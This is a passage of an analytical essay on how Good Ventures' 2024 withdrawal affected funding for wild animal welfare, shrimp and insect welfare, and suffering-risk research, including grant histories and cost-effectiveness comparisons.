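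He made a stronger claim in a podcast interview, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said that from about mid-2023 or early 2024, a good project also had to pose an *obviously* low risk to Good Ventures' reputation. He said a low risk was no longer enough because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

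Berger said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, had made the decision, and that it had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the costs and benefits. Habryka predicted that a survey of Open Philanthropy's staff would show a huge shift, with a meaningful share of their most valuable grants now out of reach. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a judgement call. Staff may not all have agreed, as an anonymous commenter had heard that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop these areas. Berger nevertheless invited other donors to get in touch about these areas, and said his staff would look for more donors.

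### How well the exits fit the score model

The score model doesn't describe the wild animal and invertebrate work well, because that work had cleared at least one bar. Open Philanthropy had been recommending grants for it, so staff presumably thought those grants cleared the bar for animal welfare. The any-bucket rule had allowed the grants, but the donor then overruled that result.

According to a reply in the forum discussion, Good Ventures kept its farm animal welfare budget the same, and any money freed by the exits would go to other work within it. How much animals lost therefore depends on what replaced the old grants. If the dropped grants scored 1.5 by the bucket's own standard and their replacements scored 1, every dollar moved would do a third less good by that standard. If the dropped grants had been only just above the bar, animals would have lost almost nothing.

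The reasons Moskovitz gave mostly concern conviction and attention, but for insects they come close to a judgement about whether the work met the funding bar. He said that funding insects meant losing the opportunity to help chickens, cows or pigs. Good Ventures may have been sincere in saying that it wasn't criticising its grantees, but Moskovitz, its co-founder, doubted that insects were a better use of money than larger animals.

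Donors have limited time as well as limited money, which puts small fields at a disadvantage. Suppose overseeing any field takes a donor 20 hours a year, and one field can use $2 million in grants while another can use $40 million. The donor gives away $100,000 per hour in the small field and $2 million per hour in the large one. If time is the constraint, the small field must do 20 times as much good per dollar to deserve the same attention. An orphan's total score, which is less than 3, is too low to make up that difference against grants at the bar.

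A donor can usually solve this problem by hiring people. One commenter asked why Good Ventures, which already delegated so much of its work to Open Philanthropy, couldn't delegate these burdens too. Moskovitz's comments suggest that he had disagreed with the results too often to trust other people's judgement by default, including Open Philanthropy's. More staff won't free up much attention for a donor who feels personally responsible for every grant.

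The worry about digital minds fits the model better. If research on them makes AI safety work harder, it should get a negative score in the bucket that pays for AI safety, like project D's vaccine kits, and the joint rule would count that harm. But Habryka thought the effect was positive. In his view, open investigation of strange questions, including wild animal and invertebrate suffering, had helped attract other major donors, among them Jaan Tallinn, and research on digital minds was directly relevant to choices about how to control AI. Neither he nor Moskovitz estimated the size of the effect, so a donor trying to add up the scores would not have known whether this one should be positive or negative.

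Dividing money by worldview may still have contributed indirectly. People tend to feel strongly about the cause that looks best by their own values, so a cause that ranks third or fourth by everyone's values may have no one to argue for it. A donor who funds only what someone feels strongly about would then overlook project A, the farming project that was worthwhile only when its benefits were added together. This is speculation. Moskovitz never mentioned how many worldviews a cause appealed to, and the animal grants he ended belonged mainly to one worldview.

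### Depending on one donor

When one donor supplies most of the money, a cause can lose its main funding through a single decision, even if grantmaking staff rate it highly. By Open Philanthropy's count, funders other than Good Ventures accounted for only about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Berger called this reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks.

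Habryka thought the dependence was even greater, estimating that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, rejected that figure. They disagreed partly because Habryka gave Open Philanthropy only partial credit for money that other donors put into joint projects. He also estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. On that estimate, the sub-causes it left had received less than $30 million a year in total, which is a small sum for Good Ventures but could be most of the money in a young field.

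According to Habryka, Good Ventures had almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, so outsiders could treat the grants as a rough guide to what staff thought was worth funding. That became harder after June 2024. Berger announced a higher bar for any recommendation that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. In its review of the year, Open Philanthropy warned that the spread of its grants across causes had become a weaker guide to what its leaders would recommend without constraints.

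Habryka also suspected that Open Philanthropy's staff would estimate value less accurately wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions related to reputation, because an adviser who keeps disagreeing with its main funder risks losing that funder's trust. This was a prediction, and he gave no examples of distorted estimates. If he was right, a low rating from staff might partly reflect what they expected the donor to refuse.

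Losing Good Ventures matters less where other donors are ready to pay. Good Ventures also told Open Philanthropy that it didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser wrote that the funders his team advised had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, but that there were too few promising projects. Wild animal work was short of money, and Wild Animal Initiative began to plan for cuts.

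Moskovitz disliked the dependence as well. He argued that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other funders for "weird" causes, not from formal control, and he offered to leave its board. When the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, began funding similar causes, he thought more large donors were coming, but the exchange collapsed in 2022. One commenter doubted that more donors would solve everything, since new ones might be less careful to avoid embarrassing the wider movement.

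Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, to over $200 million, roughly a fifth of the total. But those donors have their own preferences, and Open Philanthropy had already warned that their money could not simply be moved between causes. In October 2025, Good Ventures itself became willing to consider grants in the field of digital minds.

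## What happened to wild animal welfare?

Trillions of animals live in the wild, and many have short lives that end in hunger, disease or predation, according to *Wild Animal Initiative*, Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 review of the field's main charity. People who work on wild animal welfare want to understand how individual animals fare and to improve their lives where this is safe, whether or not humans caused the harm. Because so little is known, most of the money has gone into founding a science of the subject, often called welfare biology.

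Wild animal welfare science needs ways to tell how an animal is faring. To test a possible measure, researchers expose animals to conditions that should feel good or bad and check whether the measure changes as expected. If it does, they can use it in the field. Wild Animal Initiative's *13 new research grants awarded* (2026) includes a project by a McGill University researcher to test whether the calls of frogs in Panama reveal infection and stress. An Australian team will study bush rats before and after planned forest burns to learn how fire managers could leave the animals more refuges and escape routes.

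### Why no programme wanted it

Conservation funders already pay biologists to study wild animals, but their priorities differ from those of wild animal welfare. They mostly protect species, and a species can flourish while its members do badly. Coyotes, for instance, have spread across North America, yet those in cities face disease, parasites and conflict with people. Conservation money also goes mainly to rare animals. Mongabay's *100 species on the brink get a $200m conservation lifeline* (2026) describes a project for species that are critically endangered or already extinct in the wild. The project's average of $2 million per species is as much as Open Philanthropy used to give Wild Animal Initiative each year to study the welfare of wild animals in general. Two months later, *Nine private funders announce more than $500 million commitment* (Willis, 2026) reported another large sum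 for threatened species.

Wild Animal Initiative has almost the opposite rule. Its *Grants* criteria require applicants to study animals that the Red List, the standard inventory of extinction risk, classes as "Least Concern", or to make a clear case that their findings will apply to other animals. The charity wants to help as many animals as possible, and common species have the most members.

Farm animal funders care about individual animals, but they can usually estimate how many a grant will help. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, tries to express results as days of intense pain prevented per dollar, but it could not produce a reliable figure for Wild Animal Initiative.

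Longtermists have argued about whether wild animal welfare is a longtermist cause. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours once listed it among "other longtermist issues", which surprised some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum. One expected the work to do a lot of good over the next century or two, but doubted that it would much affect the long-run future. Another person defended the label because the field was still doing research and would not act until it knew far more. The sceptic replied that longtermism is about when the benefits arrive, and that a slow start would not delay them until the far future.

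Another commenter argued that settling space could create far more wild animals than people, because any planet that people make habitable for themselves will probably suit smaller animals too. The 80,000 Hours staff member who replied admitted that colleagues had disagreed about where to put the cause. The deciding argument was that success in such a strange cause might weaken the belief that whatever is natural is good. It might also prepare people to think about other unfamiliar minds, such as aliens or conscious machines.

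These arguments give a long-termist some reason to value the work, but little reason to prefer it to other long-termist projects. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that studying frogs or rats changes what people want for other planets. If the sceptic was right about the timing, much of the benefit would come too late to count under Open Philanthropy's 2018 near-termist standard, which covered about the next fifty years, and would be too small to impress a long-termist.

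### Who paid for it

Two small groups, Utility Farm and Wild-Animal Suffering Research, merged in 2019 to form Wild Animal Initiative. The charity and its predecessors received over $1 million from EA Funds, which pools individual donations, according to the EA Forum's entry *Wild Animal Initiative*. Animal Charity Evaluators made grants to the charity in 2019 and 2020, then named it a Top Charity in November 2020, a status previously given only to groups working mainly on farmed animals. The evaluator had considered wild animal suffering a high priority since 2015. But its *Our thinking on our recommendation of Wild Animal Initiative* explains that the field had very few organisations, all at an early stage, and that the evaluator took several years to become confident enough to support them.

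Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the field in 2019. Good Ventures' *Wild Animal Initiative — Animal Welfare Research* lists a much larger grant of $3.5 million over two years, made in June 2021. A grant of $300,000 followed in August 2022 for a new programme at New York University (NYU), which Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program* describes as a way to build up the academic field through workshops and similar activities. Wild Animal Initiative (2023) then announced $6 million from Open Philanthropy over three years.

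Open Philanthropy had no wild animal team, so the cause depended on its farm animal programme, whose staff recommended the grants to Wild Animal Initiative.

The charity grew quickly on this money. The figures below come from Siviq's *Wild Animal Initiative Inc*, a compilation of the charity's tax filings. Revenue jumped in 2021 and 2023 because the charity records a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it.

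| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.72 million | $0.34 million |
| 2020 | $0.61 million | $0.53 million |
| 2021 | $5.09 million | $0.51 million |
| 2022 | $1.75 million | $1.84 million |
| 2023 | $6.96 million | $4.41 million |
| 2024 | $2.49 million | $3.35 million |

Wild Animal Initiative's audited *Financial Statements* lists $4,413,572 in spending for 2023, more than half of it grants to other researchers. One unnamed donor supplied $5,622,192 that year, or 82% of the charity's support and revenue. That donor was almost certainly Open Philanthropy. The accountants reduced the value of promised grants by $377,808 because some of the money would arrive later, and $6 million minus that reduction is exactly $5,622,192. The $2.5 million for fellowships and regrants in Open Philanthropy's *Wild Animal Initiative academic field building* was presumably part of that $6 million.

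### The loss and the rescue

Good Ventures decided in 2024 to leave the field, but Open Philanthropy honoured its existing grants, which funded Wild Animal Initiative until June 2026 and the NYU programme until August 2025. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy to give more to NYU and to start funding new projects, perhaps including a field trial of birth control for city rats.

Later in 2024, The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before, offered to replace the lost grants through the end of 2026. The offer covered every charity that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme had regularly supported but could no longer fund. Wild Animal Initiative expected about $1 million for the second half of 2026, and the NYU programme expected about $200,000 a year for another year and a half.

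The Navigation Fund was replacing particular Open Philanthropy grants, so the field's other organisations gained nothing. These included Rethink Priorities and the charity Animal Ethics, whose work on wild animals Open Philanthropy had not been funding. The offer also did not cover new projects that Open Philanthropy might have started.

The commitment was also non-binding. According to one forum comment, The Navigation Fund did not publish a list of the charities it was rescuing because at least one of them thought being listed would hurt its reputation. Wild Animal Initiative knew of no other donor that could give at least $3 million a year and had any interest in its approach. But wild animals had not previously been a priority for The Navigation Fund, and Wild Animal Initiative saw only a moderate chance of a renewal for 2027 and a low chance after that.

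The commitment ends on 31 December 2026. The Navigation Fund planned to decide late in the year whether to pay for 2027, and neither side appears to have announced a decision by early December.

Wild Animal Initiative nevertheless planned to grow. According to *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026*, its budget was $3.77 million in 2025 and its target for 2026 was $4.1 million, of which it still had to raise $267,000 in late 2025. In June 2026 it awarded 13 grants, worth $727,658, after receiving 400 expressions of interest. The total was less than a third of what it spent on grants in 2023, although the 2023 figure may have been unusually high because of when awards fell due. It took new applications until the end of October, and in 2027 it will start offering grants to develop and test ways of helping wild animals.

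The charity has enough money to wait for a decision. At the end of 2024 it had $6.7 million in net assets, twice what it had spent that year, and $4.7 million of that was free of donor restrictions. Its executive director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, wrote in 2024 that losing Open Philanthropy's funding did not threaten the charity's existence but would greatly slow its work. If The Navigation Fund also stops funding it, the charity will probably cut grants to outside researchers first. In 2024 it expected to reduce those grants by 50% to 80% and keep most or all of its own staff.

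### What the money produced

By late 2025 Wild Animal Initiative had given grants to 84 research teams, and its own staff had published seven peer-reviewed papers, with 65 citations in total. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that each $1 million Wild Animal Initiative spent on its programmes produced about six peer-reviewed papers, five completed projects by outside researchers and one newly validated measure of welfare. The initiative's researchers had validated two such measures and nearly finished a third. One of their projects combines data on animals of different ages to estimate welfare over a whole life, which matters because so many wild animals die young.

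Other scientists have not yet widely adopted these tools. Animal Charity Evaluators also found little systematic evidence that the charity's conferences and networking led researchers to start working together independently.

The clearest result in universities is the NYU programme, which Shorb called the first academic programme devoted to wild animal welfare. Wild Animal Initiative also pays for fellowships, including $180,000 for the frog study. Its influence led one university course to add the subject in 2024, and it has proposed research hubs at up to five universities. Permanent academic jobs are so scarce that a fellow may soon have to leave the university where the charity hoped to establish a hub.

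None of this has yet produced a widely used intervention. The charity's best prospect is contraception for rodents, which could replace poisons that kill them slowly and painfully. But pilot projects have repeatedly failed to show that existing products work in the field. One forum commenter also worried that changing how people control rodents might affect other animals more than the rodents, so that even an effective product might not reduce suffering overall. A smaller project, with a $10,000 grant, will test whether moving ant colonies into replica nests made of ice does them less harm when developers clear their land.

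### Should proven charities get the money instead?

One critic on the forum compared Wild Animal Initiative with AIM, an organisation that helps people start charities. By the critic's count, AIM spent about $2 million a year, half as much as Wild Animal Initiative. It had helped launch around 30 charities, while Wild Animal Initiative and its grantees had published between 4 and 12 papers. The critic thought that people rarely listen to academics, that many published findings fail to replicate, and that it would take decades and tens of millions of dollars to learn whether the plan worked. The critic concluded that either the problem was not ready for much spending or a cheaper and more driven group should take over.

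The critic, who admitted to a bias through marriage, originally claimed that Wild Animal Initiative was several orders of magnitude less cost-effective than a leading charity. The critic gave no calculation when asked for one, and later claimed only that other groups might use the money better.

A defender replied that most new charities fail. If each costs $100,000 to start and one in five succeeds, a donor spends $500,000 for each success. The defender also pointed out that farm animal charities rely on academic research to know whether their reforms help. This is a good answer to the complaint about academics, but it doesn't show that donors should give their next dollar to wild animal research. Farm campaigners can use existing research to help animals within a year or two.

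Shorb replied that, in the charity's view, building a field is a slower way to find one good intervention but a faster way to find many. The work costs more per person than a small start-up charity because it needs scientists with rare skills. Shorb hoped for large gains within ten years. The defender had expected it to take decades before anyone could be confident that an intervention did more good than harm, but now thought some such interventions were less than a decade away.

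The value of research on wild animal welfare depends heavily on a guess about its chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farm campaign helps 10 animals per dollar and that ten years of research on wild animals costs $40 million. Spending the same money on the campaign would help 400 million animals. If the research has a 1% chance of success, it must help 40 billion animals equally well when it succeeds to match the campaign, even before counting the cost of putting the findings into practice. That number is not absurd, since there are trillions of wild animals. But if the chance is one in 10,000, the research must help 4 trillion.

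Animal Charity Evaluators built a more careful model of this kind. Even on assumptions it considered conservative, it found the research plausibly as cost-effective as the more direct work of its other recommended charities. It gave the model little weight because the inputs were speculative, and relied more on the logic of Wild Animal Initiative's plan. It has recommended the charity every year since 2020.

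Wild Animal Initiative does not claim to have evidence of animals already helped, so a donor who needs such evidence should give elsewhere. But a lack of finished interventions after seven years is a poor reason to call a research field a failure. It would be more worrying if scientists were still not using the new welfare measures in another five years, or if the intervention grants due in 2027 led to no successful trials.

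### How the field stayed alive

Wild animal welfare survived the loss of its main funder because it had time to adjust. Open Philanthropy paid out its last grants over two years, the charity had saved part of its earlier income, and one new foundation was willing to copy another funder's decisions. A younger organisation with only enough money for six months might have closed before it found new funding.

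Wild Animal Initiative then looked for more donors. In 2024 it tried to raise $240,000 by the end of the year from people giving $10,000 or less, and aimed to fund its whole budget without Open Philanthropy or The Navigation Fund by the end of 2027. It also receives a share of the money that Animal Charity Evaluators collects for its recommended charities. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026) reports a total of $1.9 million for the whole group. In 2025 Wild Animal Initiative won its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism, and it planned to hire someone to find more.

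Those foundations usually have other goals, so the field has to show them what its work could do beyond helping wild animals. NYU won mainstream funding for one project by stressing its benefits for the environment and human health. Rodent contraception could appeal to even more donors because it would spare rats a painful death, protect rare birds on islands and help cities control pests. It resembles the imaginary farming project, which had some value in every bucket.

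Wild Animal Initiative hopes to offer a prize for a contraceptive that works. The competition, including seed money for the semi-finalists, would cost $1 million to $3 million, and the charity plans to raise most of that from conservation funders, pesticide producers and donors who want fewer rats in their cities. First it wants $240,000 to bring scientists and donors together, ideally on a remote island where rats threaten native birds. An ordinary scientific meeting would cost $169,000, but its partner Conservation X Labs has found that some large donors come only if the location is exotic.

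This approach works only where helping wild animals also serves somebody else's purpose. A conservation funder may pay to clear an island of rats without poison. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether city life makes hermit crabs more fearful, a project that Wild Animal Initiative supported with $49,656 in 2026.

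## What happened to the welfare of insects, shrimp and other invertebrates?

Farmed invertebrates had a more obvious place in philanthropic budgets than wild animals, because Open Philanthropy already ran a farm animal programme. Farms raise about 440 billion shrimp a year, compared with 85 billion chickens, according to the EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025), which pools donations and makes grants. Arthropoda Foundation's *Support Critical Research on Insect Welfare* puts the number of farmed insects at over a trillion. Some of the work is also concrete. For example, a charity can buy a machine that stuns shrimp before slaughter and estimate how many shrimp will pass through it. Despite these advantages, Good Ventures left the field in 2024.

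### Fish, birds and mammals

Open Philanthropy's 2018 animal-inclusive standard covered "relevant" species of fish, birds and mammals, which a footnote explained were those it saw significant opportunities to help cheaply. Shrimp arguably met that test within a few years, but the standard gave them no weight because it was limited to those three groups.

At first the omission made little difference. By early 2023, Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity founded in 2021, was getting about 60% of its operating money from Open Philanthropy and the rest from the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Open Philanthropy's share later rose to 80–90%. Open Philanthropy also paid for research at the University of Stirling on how best to stun shrimp.

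Grants for insects and shrimp came from the same farm animal budget as grants for hens, which created the opportunity cost that troubled Moskovitz. Separate budgets keep spending on hens from using up the money meant for people, but shrimp and hens had no such separation. Someone had to compare them, and that comparison is about as uncertain as the one between hens and people.

### Shrimp against hens

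The expected value of a dollar is the number of animals it reaches, times the chance that they are sentient (able to feel anything), times how much their feelings count if they are, times the improvement for each animal.

The two middle factors usually come from Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which estimates an animal's "welfare range", the difference between the best and worst it can feel, as a fraction of a human's. The median estimates are 0.332 for a chicken and 0.031 for a shrimp, after adjusting for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The shrimp estimate is very uncertain, running from 0 at the 5th percentile to 1.149 at the 95th.

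A 2023 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum used these weights to compare stunning shrimp with campaigns to free hens from cages. Shrimp Welfare Project had agreements with two producers and expected $115,500 worth of stunners to reach 1.7 billion shrimp over three years, or about 14,800 per dollar. The analyst guessed that a suffocating or freezing shrimp suffers for 20 minutes on average, at 1.5 times the intensity of "disabling" pain, a level of pain bad enough to rule out any enjoyment. Stunning had a two-in-three chance of preventing this suffering.

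Multiplying those averages gives 14,800 × ⅓ hour × 1.5 × ⅔, or about 4,900 hours of disabling pain prevented per dollar. At a weight of 0.031, that is equivalent to about 150 hours of human pain. Rethink Priorities had estimated that hen campaigns prevented 1.7 years, or about 14,900 hours, of such pain per dollar. At a weight of 0.332, that is equivalent to about 4,900 hours of human pain. On these central figures, hen campaigns prevent more than 30 times as much weighted pain per dollar.

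When the analyst ran the calculation with ranges instead of single figures, helping hens came out, on average, only about three times as valuable as stunning shrimp. A few extreme cases closed most of the gap. In these, a simple brain feels pain more intensely because it cannot put the pain in context. When the analyst capped the weight given to a shrimp's welfare at 0.1, the average value of stunning fell by more than three-quarters.

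In *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative*, Grilo (2024) used almost the same number of shrimp per dollar and the same median weight as the 2023 analysis, yet found stunning 139 times better than cage-free campaigns. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the two analyses treat extreme pain. The 2023 analysis counted an hour of excruciating pain as 5 hours of disabling pain, while Grilo counted it as 10,000. Grilo also assumed that a suffocating shrimp spends about seven and a half minutes in excruciating pain, which at his rate would cancel more than a year of the happiest possible human life. If the shrimp would otherwise have died in ice slurry, for which Grilo assumed much less pain, stunning is about 7 times better than cage-free campaigns.

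The table shows how the ranking changes with doubts about shrimp. The last three columns give the value of stunning divided by the value of a cage-free campaign, so stunning ranks higher wherever the figure is above 1. The value of the cage-free campaign stays fixed. The chances and weights are invented, though those in the second row multiply to Rethink Priorities' median.

| Chance that shrimp are sentient | Weight if sentient | Product | 2023 analysis, central figures | Grilo, mostly suffocation | Grilo, ice slurry only |
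|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 4,500 | 220 |
| 31% | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.03 | 139 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

On the 2023 assumptions, stunning matches the other grant only if shrimp are certainly sentient and count as much as people. On Grilo's assumptions, stunning is the better grant unless the probability that shrimp are sentient, multiplied by their moral weight relative to people, falls below about 0.0002, or about 0.0045 if the alternative to stunning is ice slurry. Two people who agree about the minds of shrimp can therefore rank the grants in opposite orders because they disagree about pain.

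The weights are far from settled. Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the Moral Weight Project, later published a figure of 8% for shrimp. But shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as people, and a donor who weighted animals by neuron count would favour hens in all three columns. Fischer puts "very little stock in any specific numbers". Moskovitz was talking about insects, for which there is thinner evidence about both their minds and how to help them.

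### Does stunning work?

The last factor, the improvement for each animal, is also disputed. Matthes (2026), in *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, found only two scientific studies of electric shocks on whiteleg shrimp, the species that Shrimp Welfare Project's programme covers. Both tested four to six animals per method. In the first, shrimp began moving again 5 to 10 minutes after the shock, though their hearts never returned to normal. In the second, a strong shock followed by ice slurry cut brain activity by over 90% within two minutes in all four animals. After a weaker shock followed by slurry, only three of six showed the same drop within half an hour, which was a worse result than slurry alone.

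Matthes' main worry is that a farm might stun shrimp and then fail to keep them cold enough to die. The shrimp could wake up injured and suffocate anyway. This would leave them worse off than if they had not been stunned, and the total harm would grow with the number of shrimp.

Wojtas, replying for Shrimp Welfare Project, argued that Matthes had compared stunning with an unrealistically good ice bath. In the second study, slurry at 2.5 to 5°C took 28 minutes to bring four of five shrimp below the threshold, and the fifth never fell below it. Slurry at −2.5°C worked within four minutes, but farms in the tropics would struggle to keep it that cold during a harvest. The charity trains farm staff to stun shrimp and then put them in ice to stop them from recovering. Stirling researchers also recommended stunning followed by cold after visiting an Indian farm in April 2026.

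This is a reasonable case that the two steps together, done properly, are better than what happens on most farms, but it doesn't show how often farms do them properly. Wojtas says the charity has thousands of photos and videos from harvests but can't publish most of them because of commercial secrecy, so donors have to take much on trust.

The hen side of the comparison is also uncertain. Matthes cites a study of one American farm where more than twice as many hens died in a cage-free aviary as in conventional cages. A larger review concluded that the gap had closed as farmers gained experience, but Matthes thinks the data are too noisy to support that conclusion. The Welfare Footprint Institute still estimates that hens endure fewer hours of pain in cage-free systems, though the result depends on which harms it includes and how it weighs them.

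### Small chances and large numbers

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny chance by a huge number. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger talks someone out of their wallet by promising an astronomical reward. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the stranger can always promise a bigger one. The 2023 analysis acknowledged that the case for stunning was open to this objection, because so much of stunning's average value came from unlikely extremes.

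Defenders reply that the chance of sentience isn't tiny. British law has recognised crabs, lobsters and prawns as sentient since 2022. For insects, the Arthropoda Foundation (2025), which funds research on their welfare, cites several experiments on fruit flies. In one, flies deprived of sleep and sex developed anxiety-like states that anti-anxiety drugs eased. In another, researchers gave flies the human receptor for the chemical that makes chillies hot, and the flies starved rather than eat food containing it. The foundation calls this evidence suggestive but not decisive, and a sceptic could say that reflexes explain some of it. But a donor who finds it even moderately persuasive would put the chance of sentience far above one in a million.

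This reply is awkward because its reasoning also applies beyond insects. In a reply to the foundation, Grilo argued that soil animals deserve research money before farmed insects do. Grilo estimated that the soil contains about 13 billion nematodes, which are roughly microscopic worms, for every farmed fly larva and mealworm. What people eat affects how land is used, which affects soil animals, so almost any change in diet could matter more to them than to the farmed animals. Under one of Grilo's assumptions about weight, stunning shrimp would affect soil animals more than the shrimp if farmed fish replaced just 0.04% of the shrimp concerned. Grilo couldn't say whether the effect on soil animals would be good or bad.

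Fischer, who helps choose the foundation's grants, would not rely on the numbers to that extent. He thinks the evidence for most arthropods (the group that includes insects, shrimp and mites) is too sparse for meaningful probabilities: "We’re squarely in the domain of the precautionary, not the probabilistic." He would rather start with farmed insects, because there is some behavioural and physiological evidence about them and producers can act on what researchers find. Grilo answered that the same caution could justify helping only vertebrates, since comparing a shrimp with a human also means basing guesses on other guesses. He added that scientists once had no good evidence about fly larvae either.

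Fischer's position seems the more workable guide to choosing research, but precaution justifies only spending something on shrimp and insects. It doesn't determine how much to spend, or whether a shrimp grant is better than a hen grant, and a manager with one budget for all farm animals has to make that comparison. A donor could set aside a fixed share of the animal budget for invertebrates, for much the same reason that Open Philanthropy separated hens from people, and then compare invertebrate grants only with one another.

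### Who pays now

The Navigation Fund, the foundation that rescued Wild Animal Initiative, also agreed to replace Shrimp Welfare Project's lost funding through at least the end of 2026. In late 2025, Boddy reported in *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B Ambition* that the charity had no funding gap. It had commitments for 24 stunners, which it expected to reach about 4.5 billion shrimp a year, or 1,400 a year for each dollar spent. These projections are based on what producers have promised. In April 2025, the charity had agreed to supply 17 stunners, but most were not yet in place.

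Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025) puts the charity's 2024 revenue at $2.9 million and estimates that it could use $3.6 million a year in 2026 and 2027. Boddy has larger plans, including projects that could use $5 million to $10 million and help the charity reach 100 billion shrimp a year by 2030.

Rethink Priorities fared less well after the change. Good Ventures had funded much of its work over the previous 18 months, including its publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but the organisation's other invertebrate projects had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities later expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026, all from donations designated for that purpose. It did not plan to add any unrestricted funds, partly because several of the donors who provide them preferred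 other uses.

The EA Animal Welfare Fund has filled some of the gaps. Its $290,000 in seed money allowed the International Council for Animal Welfare to start campaigns against retailers over shrimp. Within ten months, six European chains had agreed to require stunning and to phase out cutting off the eyestalks of breeding shrimp. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) lists the next round of support:

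- $148,000 from a partner organisation, on the fund's recommendation, to continue those campaigns in 2026
- $137,000 over two years for Crustacean Compassion, which wants British law to ban practices such as boiling crustaceans alive
- $214,678 for Rethink Priorities to hire someone to lead its work on neglected animals and respond quickly to new opportunities

Other donors are interested too. Farmed Animal Funders' *Beneath the Surface* describes a group that gave over $1.5 million to nine organisations working on aquatic animals in 2025, though that sum covers fish as well as shrimp.

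Shrimp and insect work had several funders by late 2026 but still relied heavily on one, the Navigation Fund. Its commitments to Shrimp Welfare Project and to Rethink Priorities' insect work both run out at the end of December, and neither organisation appears to have announced a renewal by early December. The EA Animal Welfare Fund would struggle to replace that money. In late 2025 it had $8.4 million committed towards a 2026 target of $20 million, and it mostly supports work on other animals.

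### Machines before research

Concrete projects raised money much more easily than research into what invertebrates feel and need. The Arthropoda Foundation spent about $175,000 in 2025, including about $160,000 on seven studies. Its total spending was a sixteenth of Shrimp Welfare Project's 2024 revenue. It wanted at least $205,000 for 2026 and was $55,000 short. It had no paid staff, and a part-time employee would have cost another $45,000.

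Arthropoda Foundation's *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science* says the field is underfunded because traditional science funders won't pay for it and donors in effective altruism prefer advocacy to research. A shrimp stunner also suits the way farm animal funders already choose grants, since they can calculate the number of shrimp stunned per dollar. A study of what fly larvae need may help far more animals or none, and nobody can estimate how many in advance.

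But the preference for concrete results can't be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy gave millions to Wild Animal Initiative, which also pays for basic research. Most of the charity's research grants have gone to work on vertebrates, which received $4.9 million compared with $0.46 million for invertebrates. Doubts about whether insects feel anything probably put donors off, and a new foundation run by volunteers can't spend millions well.

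Research has found more support when tied to a particular remedy. Open Philanthropy paid for the Stirling work because it could improve how shrimp are stunned. The Arthropoda Foundation has found a laboratory willing to develop electrical stunning for black soldier fly larvae, which producers now often microwave, bake or boil alive.

Even among concrete projects, the one with the highest estimated good per dollar doesn't always get the most money. Shrimp Welfare Project also helps Indian farmers clear sludge from their ponds, which improves the water. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that this programme prevented 299 "suffering-adjusted days" per dollar, compared with 47 for stunning. Shrimp Welfare Project still expects to spend about 90% of its budget on stunning and is turning the Indian programme into a separate organisation. A typical pond holds about 100,000 shrimp, while a single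 stunner can process 100 million a year, so the charity can spend far more on stunning without adding many staff.

Matthes thinks donors should fund research before they expand any of this work. Wojtas replies that putting machines on farms often makes the most useful research possible, and that without access to real harvests the charity's understanding would stay largely theoretical. Both have a point, but the machines are now in use and the charity has begun to shift its effort towards checking them. It is considering cameras that would detect whether shrimp still move after stunning. Footage of thousands of shrimp on working farms would probably resolve more of Matthes' questions than another laboratory test of six shrimp.

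## What happened to research on suffering risks?

Researchers on suffering risks, or "s-risks", are trying to prevent disasters that have never happened, so they have no equivalent to a shrimp charity's count of the animals that pass through a stunner. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the field's main research group, describes futures in which a significant fraction of all sentient beings live in intense misery with no way out.

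According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019), suffering risks could come from malevolence, accident or conflict. For example, a dictator might use advanced technology to torment enemies forever, or two powerful AI systems might carry out terrible threats against each other. The center thinks the worst cases would most likely involve AI.

### A narrower target

Concern about s-risks is long-termist, but much long-termist money goes to helping civilisation survive, which a donor who worries mainly about suffering may not value highly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving civilisation has a 99% chance of a good future, which one donor values at 100 units, and a 1% chance of a terrible one, which the same donor values at −1,000. If extinction counts as zero, survival is worth 99 − 10 = 89 units on average to this donor. A second donor who gives suffering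 ten times as much weight would value the terrible future at −10,000, so survival would be worth 99 − 100 = −1. Although they agree on the probabilities, the first donor would consider a grant that makes extinction less likely excellent, while the second would consider it slightly harmful.

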